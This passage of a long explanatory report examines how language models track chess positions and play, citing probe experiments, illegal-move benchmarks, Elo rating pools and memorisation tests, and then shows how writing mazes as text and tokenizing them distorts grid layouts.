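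Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's internal board. In one example, the network was about to move a pawn from c2 to c3. He subtracted the probe's direction for a pawn on c2 from the hidden states, left the PGN text unchanged and had the network choose five new moves. He did this in 5,000 positions and checked the moves against a board without the deleted piece. The unaltered network's moves were legal on that board 40.5% of the time, mostly because it often moved the missing piece. Deleting the piece from the internal board raised the figure to 92.0%.

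Measured against the real board, however, the deletion lowered the share of legal moves from 99.9% to 85.4%. Some of the new illegal moves went to squares that were occupied on the real board but empty on the altered one, such as a queen's move to c2. A person who knew the rules but had forgotten about the pawn would make the same mistake. The network can therefore break the rules because it relies on a representation of the board that contains an error.

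### Chatbots on familiar and unfamiliar boards

All these networks trained only on games, whereas chess makes up a small part of a chatbot's training text. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), a benchmark from the search company Kagi, tested OpenAI's models on 1,000 positions, asking for the best move in each. In tests between March and May 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an illegal move in 68.3% of cases, GPT-4 in 18.3% and GPT-4o in 12.7%. In August 2025, the data science platform Kaggle held an exhibition tournament for leading models. According to The Spectator's *LLM chess*, most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

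Reasoning models can work out the state of a chessboard very accurately when they can write out their steps. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, October 2025) tested 15 models on 3,500 questions. Its easiest category included listing all the legal moves in a position and updating a FEN string after up to fifteen moves, and answers had to be exactly right to count. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% in this category.

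GPT-5 still made some basic errors on the benchmark, including placing a knight on the wrong square and using pieces that did not exist. When Wen and colleagues added a list of all the pieces and their squares to the prompts, performance improved significantly. The FEN string already contained the same information, so at least part of the difficulty was reading it.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reading on unusual boards in *Beyond Accuracy*. They asked six models to evaluate positions in hundredths of a pawn, then gave them altered versions with the same correct answer. In one test, they removed all the pawns, which move in only one direction, and rotated the boards by 180 degrees. The other pieces move the same way on a rotated board, so the evaluation should not change.

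All six models failed this test, which Hu and colleagues ran in late 2025. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, but its evaluations of the original and rotated boards were within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's figure was 1.6%, although it was consistent on 76.0% of pairs when the board was mirrored from left to right. Mirroring leaves each rank in its usual place in the FEN string, while rotation puts White's back rank first, where Black's normally appears.

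The models were instructed to give no evaluation if a position was illegal, and they gave none for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions. In 818 of these cases, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, listed white kings on d1 and e1. A black king on e8 lands on d1 after the rotation, so the model may have mistaken it for a white one, but this doesn't explain the king on e1.

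The positions received only 355 refusals before they were rotated, so most of the problem lies in the rotation. Some of the failure may be due to the positions themselves, which Hu and colleagues made from random moves. Five of the six models also answered without reasoning first. Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason first and still failed, although it sometimes ran out of tokens before it could answer.

Hu and colleagues also included 500 positions that really were illegal, with faults such as two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank. The share that each model rejected was:

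| Model, late 2025 | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% |

A high score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model can recognise illegal positions, because the models also rejected so many legal ones.

### ChessBench and the list of legal moves

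The most recent figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote on 28 July 2026 about a benchmark of the same name. They are second-hand, so they deserve less confidence than the other results here. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the name earlier, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, for a different collection of ten million games.

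The benchmark's "coherence" score multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal moves. Neither share can be lower than their product, so a coherence of 0.915 means at most 8.5% of games contained an illegal move.

| Model, July 2026 | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 19.0% |
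| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% |

The main argument in Claude's summary is that an unspecified version of Claude Opus can't keep track of the board by itself. As confirmation, the summary cites the model's share of legal moves, which rose from 8% to 73% when the prompt listed all the legal moves.

The comparison shows less than that. A model given a list of legal moves can copy one without knowing the position or the rules. The model still gave an illegal move 27% of the time, so it must have had another problem, such as ignoring part of the prompt or writing its answer in the wrong format. That problem could also explain some of the failures without the list. The starting figure of 8% is strange too, since Claude Fable 5 must have made legal moves at least 76% of the time to reach its coherence score. Supplying a list of pieces, as Wen and colleagues did, is a better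 test because the model still has to apply the rules.

The summary also attributes weak play to losing track of the board, which doesn't fit the benchmark's own rankings well. GPT-5.4 ranked first for coherence but fourth for rating, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for rating and third for coherence. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when they could ask for the legal moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, treats representing a position and understanding its consequences as separate abilities.

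### Does an illegal move show that there is no board?

In a June 2025 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known case that language models lack world models, by which he means lasting internal records of some part of the world that a system keeps up to date. An ordinary chess program stores the board and updates it after every move. Language models have trained on the rules and huge numbers of games, and they can recite the rules on request, but they still make illegal moves. Marcus concludes that they imitate what people write about chess without having a working model of the game. Chess has fixed rules and only 64 squares, so if models fail there, he sees little reason to trust them with more complicated parts of the world.

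The other side replies that a model can represent the board and still make mistakes. Karvonen's network is the clearest example, because he showed that it represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Its moves are legal 99.8% of the time, so if errors are independent, it would finish about 92% (0.998⁴⁰) of forty-move games without an illegal move. The other 8% is close to the upper limit for GPT-5.4 on ChessBench. Since Karvonen's network would have this error rate despite representing the board, a similar rate can't prove that another model has no such representation.

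A less certain example is an Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on about 110,000 championship games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Their probes misread 9.4% of squares, compared with 26% for an untrained network, so the network seems to have learned an imperfect representation of the board. It is less clear that the network uses this representation, because Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on a network trained on human games.

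The specialised networks of Toshniwal and Karvonen are also transformers, and much smaller than the chatbots, so a transformer can learn to represent a chessboard if it trains on enough games. This rules out the explanation in Claude's summary of ChessBench, which attributes the chatbots' failures to their architecture.

None of this proves that chatbots have learned to keep track of the board, and their errors suggest that they often haven't. Toshniwal and colleagues' best network mostly tracked the pieces correctly, and its remaining errors resembled the illegal Nxd4, in which a player overlooks a pin. Chatbots have made many errors like the illegal Nc6, which depends on a piece that isn't there. Extra pieces appeared in ChatGPT's games in 2023, GPT-5 made up pieces in 2025, and the six models in the rotation test reported hundreds of nonexistent kings. The rotation test is the strongest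 evidence for Marcus's view because the models misread unfamiliar arrangements even though the prompt gave the whole position and they didn't have to follow a game.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a world model. If a world model has to be stable and reliable, as Marcus's definition suggests, a system that often makes illegal moves doesn't have one, regardless of probe results. If it only has to be an internal representation that affects the moves, Karvonen's network has one. GPT-5's 97% is hard to classify under either definition because a reasoning model can track the board in the text it writes instead of in its hidden states.

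Sorting illegal moves by cause would help settle the factual part of the dispute, which counting more of them won't do, because a coherence score doesn't distinguish a missed pin from an imaginary knight. Researchers could also repeat Karvonen's deletion in a general open-weight model. If the model stopped moving the deleted piece and began moving others through its square, that would show it uses an internal board, even if it often made illegal moves in ordinary games. If the deletion had no such effect, that would only weakly support Marcus, because the model might store the board in a form the probe misses, as Othello-GPT did with its black and white discs.

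## Choosing a good chess move: training data, prompt format and search

A typical chess position offers about thirty legal moves, and most of them make the player's situation worse, so a program can always find a legal move and still play terribly. In *LLM Chess*, GPT-4o played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, and could ask for a list of the legal moves on every turn. It won one game, lost two and drew 27. GPT-4o could keep making legal moves but rarely checkmated its opponent, so the games lasted 195 moves on average, counting both sides' moves, close to the test's limit of 200.

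### What an Elo rating measures

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, computed from results against a particular pool of opponents. The difference between two ratings predicts how a match will go. If a player has rating *R* and the opponent has rating *Q*, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10ᵈ), where *d* = (*Q* − *R*) / 400.

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by Kaggle on which language models play each other, and gives Gemini 3 Pro a chess rating of 1325 and o3 a rating of 1009. Here *d* is (1009 − 1325)/400, or −0.79, and 10 to that power is about 0.16, so Gemini's expected score against o3 is 1/(1 + 0.16), or about 0.86 per game. In a hundred games, it might score 86 points by winning 80, drawing 12 and losing 8.

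To rate a new player, researchers use the formula to find the value of *R* at which the expected scores add up to the player's actual score. Someone who scores 15 points in 30 games against an opponent rated 750 gets a rating of 750. The method cannot rate a player who loses every game, because a lower rating always fits the results better.

The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating in a pool would not change any prediction. The scale therefore needs a fixed reference point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. A public leaderboard, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, instead uses chess engines with fixed ratings, including a program that plays random moves and is rated 400. It has no minimum rating, so some models have negative ratings.

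On this leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 1963, which is 638 points more than in Game Arena. The difference varies irregularly from model to model, so the two rating pools differ in more than their zero point. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Game Arena | ChessBenchLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1963 at high effort, 623 at medium |
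| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 1755 at high effort, 1866 at medium |
| o3 | 1009 | 1334 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 1072 at high effort |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | 1445 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −55 with reasoning |

Game Arena and ChessBenchLLM use different opponents and settings, and their ratings differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro leads o3 by 316 points in one pool and 629 in the other, but at medium effort it trails o3 by 711. Grok 4.1 Fast is well below GPT-5.2 in Game Arena and well above it on ChessBenchLLM. Some ratings are also based on few games. The ChessBenchLLM rating for o3 comes from 27 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 1079 to 1589.

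Two more ratings for o3 show that a single rating is a poor guide to its playing strength. *LLM Chess* rated it 758 at low reasoning effort, on a scale based on Chess.com. After o3 won Kaggle's exhibition tournament in August 2025, Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gave it an estimated human rating of 1686.

### The odd strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

For years, one of the best chess players among language models was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an obscure completion model that OpenAI released in September 2023. Its rating on ChessBenchLLM is 1643, the highest of any model that doesn't reason before answering. GPT-4, in its chat form, is rated 6, and the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo is rated −500. Both are below a program that moves at random, presumably because that program never makes an illegal move. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from July 2026, is rated only 1587 at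 high effort, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight drew attention to this anomaly and tested possible explanations. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises the results. Dynomight's main theory was that the chat format suppresses an ability the models have. A completion model only has to continue a PGN record, whereas a chat model has to answer a user's request for a move. The chat model's training data probably contained millions of game records but very few games played through conversation.

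Dynomight got GPT-4o to play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the prompt in two ways. Dynomight included three examples of a list of moves followed by a valid next move, and had the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Finding the prompt, format or settings under which a model shows an ability it has is called elicitation. These experiments are good evidence for the theory because GPT-4o's weights stayed the same, so the better prompts can't have taught it chess in any lasting way.

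It is less clear why repeating the moves helps. Repeating them puts a game record directly before the new move, as in the training data. It also gives the model many more forward passes to work out the position.

A prompt can't elicit an ability that training didn't produce, and OpenAI's choice of data probably mattered here. Willison quotes a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. The next move in such a game is usually sensible, so a model that learns to predict it will play sensible moves, even though nothing in its training rewards winning. If the data had included every beginner's game on the internet, the most probable next move would often have been a mistake.

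Willison suggests that this also explains why no other company's models had shown any skill at chess by late 2024. This explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4 and doesn't mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Other companies also hadn't published enough about their training data for anyone to check whether they left chess out.

### Playing from patterns and playing by search

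A completion model that continues a game record chooses each move in a single forward pass. Conventional chess engines search through possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen or bring out a knight. Right after the capture, White is a pawn ahead. But if Black can then take the queen, which players usually value at nine pawns, White ends up eight pawns behind. An engine that looks only one move ahead takes the pawn, while one that also considers Black's best reply brings out the knight.

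The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. With thirty moves available each time, there are 900 possible sequences after one move by each side and 810,000 after two. Stockfish examines millions of positions per second and skips branches that can't affect its choice.

A network can learn to do without much of this search. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from ten million games, producing about 15 billion values. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these values. The best one plays without explicit search and reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, or fast chess, on the website Lichess. The median grandmaster's blitz rating there is 2730, but blitz favors the network because people have little time to calculate.

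This shows that a transformer can recognise a strong move in one pass, although Stockfish had already done the search when it produced the training data. Ordinary game records are much less informative because they contain the move someone played but no values for the moves that the player rejected. Most of what a chatbot learns about chess comes from such records and from people's comments on them.

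### A language model with a chess network inside

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a system with about four billion parameters. Queen combines SmolLM3, a small general language model with little chess training, with a network from the Leela Chess Zero project. The Leela network processes the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. Extra attention layers let SmolLM3 use the Leela network's hidden states at every token it writes.

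SmolLM3 first had to learn what those hidden states meant. Bhaskar and colleagues trained only the connecting layers and some new tokens for squares and pieces, using questions that a program could answer. The questions progressed from simple ones, such as which pieces are on the g-file, to harder ones, such as which pieces would attack d5 after a given move. The researchers then trained the model on sample explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which it had a rating of 1782.

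The rest of Queen's strength came from seven rounds of learning from its own analysis. In each round, the model suggested three moves for each of about 400,000 positions and explained the positions that would result. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. The researchers discarded merged explanations whose moves Stockfish rated worse than those in the first version, and trained the model on the others. The model thus learned to write, without looking ahead, what it had previously found by looking one move ahead, and the next round started from there. The rating rose to 2697, with one drop along the way.

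To find out how much Leela contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of every piece and its square. The version without Leela scored 514. They ran this test before the seven rounds, so the score should be compared with the 1782 that the version with Leela had at that stage, not its later 2697. Another model in the paper, C1-4B, lost all 32 of its games and also scored 514, so that figure is best read as "too weak to measure". In 1,000 tactical puzzles, the first move was free of serious mistakes 73.9% of the time with Leela and 9.7% without it.

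A third version kept Leela but skipped the training questions. It also got 514, and it scored only 1.3% on the puzzles. A language model can't use an expert network that it hasn't learned to interpret. Nobody has tested how far the seven rounds would have improved the version without Leela.

Queen seems to be more than Leela with a language interface. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen disagreed with Leela's choice 538 times, though some of these disagreements may be noise because the moves are about equally good. Queen explains chess less well than it plays. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the use of chess concepts in Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own.

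### What written reasoning adds

General chatbots have no chess network, but a reasoning model can do a slow kind of search in writing. It can write that a capture loses the queen, reject the move and try another. It can also write down where the pieces are.

*LLM Chess* compared 15 reasoning models with 29 others. Against the random opponent, the reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average and the others won 0.7%. Much of this gap comes from failures to give a valid action rather than from how well the models judge positions. The models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games this way, compared with 24.4% for the reasoning models.

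Comparing one model at two settings is more informative. When *LLM Chess* raised o4-mini's effort from low to medium, blunders (moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points) fell from 11.2% to 4.2% of its moves. Moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in four modes. Nearly all played poorly in "bullet" mode, where they had to give their move at once. Most did best in the modes that showed them the position and let them reason. In "blindfold" mode, they received only the moves of the game, as a conversation, and had to reconstruct the board. A few, including o3 and GPT-4.1, still played competently.

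No model in ChessArena beat Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur, even though most of the models received a list of legal moves. Liu and colleagues limited reasoning models to 16,384 tokens per answer, which may have cut some of them off in difficult positions. The ChessArena result is now out of date, as models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have higher ratings on ChessBenchLLM than Maia-1100, which is rated 1628.

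More reasoning doesn't help every model equally. These are ChessBenchLLM's ratings for four models at different levels of effort:

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |

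GPT-5.5 gained about 400 points from a little reasoning, but additional reasoning brought no further gain. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1,340 points when its reasoning effort was raised from medium to high, while its cost per game rose from $0.26 to $2.19.

Google describes its models' chess differently. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down the moves worth considering, much as people do. The models' written reasoning does use familiar ideas, such as pawn structure and king safety. But if the models relied mainly on recognition, reducing the effort should not have weakened Gemini 3 Pro's play so much. Shallower search explains only part of the decline, because the model also kept track of the board less well, with 4.8% of its first attempts illegal at medium effort compared with 0.3% at high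 effort.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model that has memorised good moves should play much worse in positions that nobody has written about. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this with three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the first set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the second set, a program made ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database. For the third, it put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

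Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and counted every illegal move as 1,000. The table gives GPT-5's average loss at two levels of effort and the number of tokens it used at the higher level. The average losses are partly worked out from the percentages in the paper.

| Positions | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Tokens, moderate effort |
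|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 3,426 |
| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 11,800 |
| Random placement | 846 | 299 | 16,953 |

At minimal effort, GPT-5 gave an illegal move in at least 70% of the randomly placed positions, and its legal moves in those positions were no better than random ones. Newer models from other companies also struggled with these positions at their lowest settings. Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of randomly placed ones, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2% and 72.0%. Claude's figures include answers in an invalid format, which made up 14.4% of its answers overall.

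Some of the increase in loss must come from the positions themselves. Randomly placed pieces are often open to immediate capture, so a careless move does more harm than in a quiet opening. The illegal moves are better evidence, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge, because the rules are the same in all three sets. However, they had no human players for comparison and gave every position in FEN. Dynomight's experiments suggest that the format could affect the results.

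Pleiss and colleagues conclude that chain of thought mostly amplifies memorisation. They point out that the loss in positions with randomly placed pieces was about 16 times the loss in familiar ones at minimal reasoning effort, and about 25 times at moderate effort. But their figures also support a more favourable reading, because reasoning reduced the loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 85% in positions that followed random moves and were not in the database. Memorisation can't easily explain the larger improvement in new positions. Reasoning seems to work well when a position resembles normal chess, and less well when the pieces could hardly have reached their squares in a real game.

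Full games show a similar pattern. In Game Arena, the models were about level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. Models that had to retry many illegal or badly formatted moves made only about 10–20% of those retries in the first half of the game. All the models also favoured the Sicilian Defence, one of the best-known openings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second competition in which games began from the 20 most popular openings on Lichess, and the ranking hardly changed. Because these openings are so common, they made the games more varied but not unfamiliar.

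Training on chess can also produce high scores on a narrow task. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, on chess positions paired with their best moves. In puzzles that required checkmate in one, two or three moves, a version trained on 13 million puzzle positions found the right move 81.7% of the time. ChessGPT, a three-billion-parameter language model with extra training on chess, scored 27.9%. Another version of KinGPT, trained only on positions from games between chess engines, scored 2.2%.

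Tang attributes such scores to pattern matching. But KinGPT had not trained on any of the test positions, so the patterns it learned also worked on new positions of the same kind. The comparison between the two versions is also hard to interpret, because the successful one trained on about 240 times as many positions. The experiment does show that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of general understanding, since KinGPT got one without being able to do anything else.

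### Puzzles and rankings in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new positions to try to prevent models from answering from memory. In each simulated game, a program plays the first six moves for each side at random, and Stockfish, set to a random strength, plays the rest. Stockfish at full strength then looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program removes puzzles with an obvious solution, such as taking an undefended piece. Models receive the position in FEN, may write up to a million tokens and must give exactly the right move.

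Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. One player accidentally saw the answer to a puzzle, so Epoch AI left that puzzle out.

| Rating | Correct | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 |
| 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | Not reported |
| 2000 (online) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 |
| 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 |

When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%, no better than the weakest of the five human players. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the people were given a harder sample of the puzzles, on which models averaged 5.4 percentage points less than on the full set. Each person was given only 20 puzzles, so the ranking of the human players is partly luck.

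An audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their tokens without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. That month, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, in which the software prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off and to move immediately if its token budget runs out. Epoch AI describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones.

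Leading models do better on puzzles when the scoring is more lenient. Bhaskar and colleagues tested models on 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess and accepted any first move that didn't reduce the expected win rate by 10% or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro found an acceptable move in 82.5% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol in 81.9%. When every move of the predicted continuation had to meet the standard, the figures fell to 66.9% and 65.1%.

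The Game Arena results came out in September 2026, but they cover models chosen in February. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash lead by about 300 points, and the difference between the two is too small to be meaningful. ChessBenchLLM includes newer models:

| Model and effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
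| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |

ChessBenchLLM estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is strong for an amateur but well short of the 2500 that a grandmaster normally needs. The estimate is rough because it is based on a small number of games. Ratings for the same model can also differ widely between scales tied to the same website. Bhaskar and colleagues' figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201, is close to ChessBenchLLM's, but they rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, 484 points higher than ChessBenchLLM does.

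Google's models hold the first nine places among language models on ChessBenchLLM. They may have trained on more chess or may reason better about it, but a ranking can't show which. Their lead doesn't extend to every game of strategy. Game Arena also had models play 180,000 hands of poker each, and Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at chess, lost an average of 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands. GPT-5.2, which was almost 400 points behind it at chess, won an average of 47 big blinds per hundred hands.

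## How a grid loses its shape when written as text

A maze, like a chess position in FEN, usually reaches a language model as one long line of symbols, written row by row, so a square and the one below it end up a full row apart. A person looking at the printed maze doesn't notice this because the rows line up on paper.

### Twenty-five squares in a line

In this maze, S is the start, G is the goal, a dot is an open square and # is a wall:

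```
S.#..
#.#.#
....#
.##..
...#G
```

Rows and columns are numbered from zero, and each position is written with the row first, so the start is (0,0) and the goal is (4,4). The shortest route has eight steps: right, down, down, right, right, down, right, down.

The model also receives the line breaks. With ↵ for a line break, the maze becomes:

```
S.#..↵#.#.#↵....#↵.##..↵...#G
```

If a grid is *w* squares wide, each row takes up *w* + 1 characters, and the square in row *r* and column *c* is at position

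(*w* + 1)*r* + *c*,

counting from zero. Here the square (2,1) is at position 13. Its left and right neighbours are at 12 and 14, but the square above it is at 7 and the one below is at 19. In a maze 25 squares wide, the squares above and below would be 26 characters away instead of six. The line also brings together squares that are far apart. The last square of the top row is at position 4 and the first square of the next row is at position 6, although they are on opposite sides of the maze.

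Attention can compare two tokens at any distance, but the model has to work out which tokens to compare. It can do this either by counting from the line breaks or by learning a different distance for each grid width.

Many mazes have thin walls between squares instead of walls that fill whole squares, and these mazes take more symbols to draw. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) describes turning a maze of *n* by *n* squares into a board of 2*n* + 1 by 2*n* + 1 symbols, so that every possible wall has a place. A five-by-five maze then needs 121 symbols, and each step down crosses two rows of text.

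### When the tokenizer merges squares

These distances assume one token per character, but byte-pair encoding merges symbols that often appear together. Suppose a tokenizer has learned to merge two dots, then two pairs of dots, and also two wall symbols. It would split the maze like this:

| Row | Tokens | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `S` `.` `#` `..` `↵` | 0–4 |
| 1 | `#` `.` `#` `.` `#` `↵` | 5–10 |
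| 2 | `....` `#` `↵` | 11–13 |
| 3 | `.` `##` `..` `↵` | 14–17 |
| 4 | `..` `.` `#` `G` | 18–21 |

The squares (1,1) and (1,3) are tokens 6 and 8, and the squares directly below them are both inside token 11, so one step down covers five tokens in column 1 and three in column 3. On the shortest route, the two steps from (2,1) to (2,3) stay inside token 11. If (2,2) became a wall, row 2 would need two more tokens, and every later token would shift by two places.

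Real tokenizers are just as irregular. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stuck in the Matrix* that OpenAI's tokenizer can put up to about 32 dots into one token but often splits shorter runs in two. Leaving open squares blank doesn't avoid the problem, because tokenizers can merge spaces too. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), commercial tokenizers that merge whitespace, except GPT-2's, do so in their first merge.

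Putting a space between the symbols keeps them in separate tokens, and Bai and colleagues used this layout for most of their tests. They expected tokenization to matter, and its effect varied by task. Models were better at saying which quarter of a grid of dots contained an X when there were no spaces, probably because they had fewer tokens to count and the X stood out more. But when they had to find a word in a grid of letters, accuracy fell more steeply without spaces, because the tokenizer joined neighbouring letters into arbitrary chunks. Merging squares into one token seems to do little harm when they are all empty, but more when the task depends on what each one contains.

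### Coordinates and connections

The same maze can also be written as coordinates:

```
Size: 5 by 5. Start: (0,0). Goal: (4,4).
Walls: (0,2) (1,0) (1,2) (1,4) (2,4) (3,1) (3,2) (4,3)
```

In this format, the square below (2,1) is always (3,1), however wide the maze is. The model receives the coordinates of every position and finds a neighbour by adding one to a coordinate or subtracting one from it. It still has to check the list of walls to determine that (3,1) is blocked.

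A list of connected squares leaves out the walls and gives every possible step:

```
(0,0)-(0,1)  (0,1)-(1,1)  (0,3)-(0,4)  (0,3)-(1,3)
(1,1)-(2,1)  (1,3)-(2,3)  (2,0)-(2,1)  (2,0)-(3,0)
(2,1)-(2,2)  (2,2)-(2,3)  (2,3)-(3,3)  (3,0)-(4,0)
(3,3)-(3,4)  (3,4)-(4,4)  (4,0)-(4,1)  (4,1)-(4,2)
```

To find the legal steps from (2,1), the model looks for the three pairs that contain it. It doesn't have to count characters or check for walls, but it still has to find the route. The list also gets long for large grids. An open 5-by-5 grid has 40 connections, and a 25-by-25 grid has 1,200.

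### Changing only the format

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) compared six ways of describing a grid to a Llama 3 model, using a task that needs hardly any planning. The model had to move an agent to a goal on an empty five-by-five grid, one step at a time. Two of the descriptions used coordinates, two were drawings made of symbols or words, and two were in prose.

Coordinates worked best overall, and the gap was widest for mid-sized models. The model with 8 billion parameters reached the goal in 66% of trials when it received coordinates in JSON, a common data format, and in 30% with the best of the drawings and prose descriptions. The largest model, with 90 billion parameters, succeeded in 98% of trials with JSON and more than 74% with every other format. A model given coordinates only has to compare numbers. For example, it moves right if the goal's column number is higher than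 the agent's. It has to work out those numbers first if it is given a drawing. The grids had no walls to avoid, so most failures with the drawings must have come from misreading the layout.

Martorell also trained linear probes to predict the positions of the agent and the goal from the 8-billion-parameter model's hidden states. The probes worked best around layer 5 for coordinates and prose, but around layer 10 for drawings, which suggests that a drawing takes more computation to read. Probes trained on one format mostly failed on the others.

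Some units, which are single numbers inside the network, tracked position in all six formats: 448 followed the agent's column, 258 its row and 373 whether it was at the edge. No unit stood for one particular square in every format. When Martorell silenced the units that tracked position, the model still reached the goal in 62% of trials, compared with 59% when it was intact. This test gives no evidence that Llama's navigation depends on the units shared across formats, unlike Karvonen's experiment, in which deleting a piece from the chess network's internal board changed its moves. Llama may rely instead on the many more units that work with only one format.

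The way a prompt marks a square can affect how accurately a model reads it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, asked models what a marked square in a text grid contained. They first put the mark in a second grid of the same shape, so a model had to find the matching place in the original. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model that accepts text and images, answered 27.5% of these questions correctly. When they instead put brackets around the square in the original grid, it answered 85.8% correctly.

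*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* compares drawings and lists of connected squares on real mazes. The table gives the percentage of 50 mazes of each size that four models solved with a chain of thought:

| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, drawing | 7×7, list | 7×7, drawing | 9×9, list | 9×9, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
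| DeepSeek Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

On the smallest mazes, the list gave Gemini an advantage only when the prompt asked for reasoning. With a plain prompt, it solved 8% of them from lists and 34% from drawings. When asked to reason first, it solved 86% from lists and still 34% from drawings. When asked to give the route first and explain its reasoning afterwards, it solved 78% from lists and 30% from drawings, so the reasoning didn't have to come before the answer. The model can look up each step in a list as it writes the route, but in a drawing it has to find the square above or below again at every step, and one miscount can make the route wrong.

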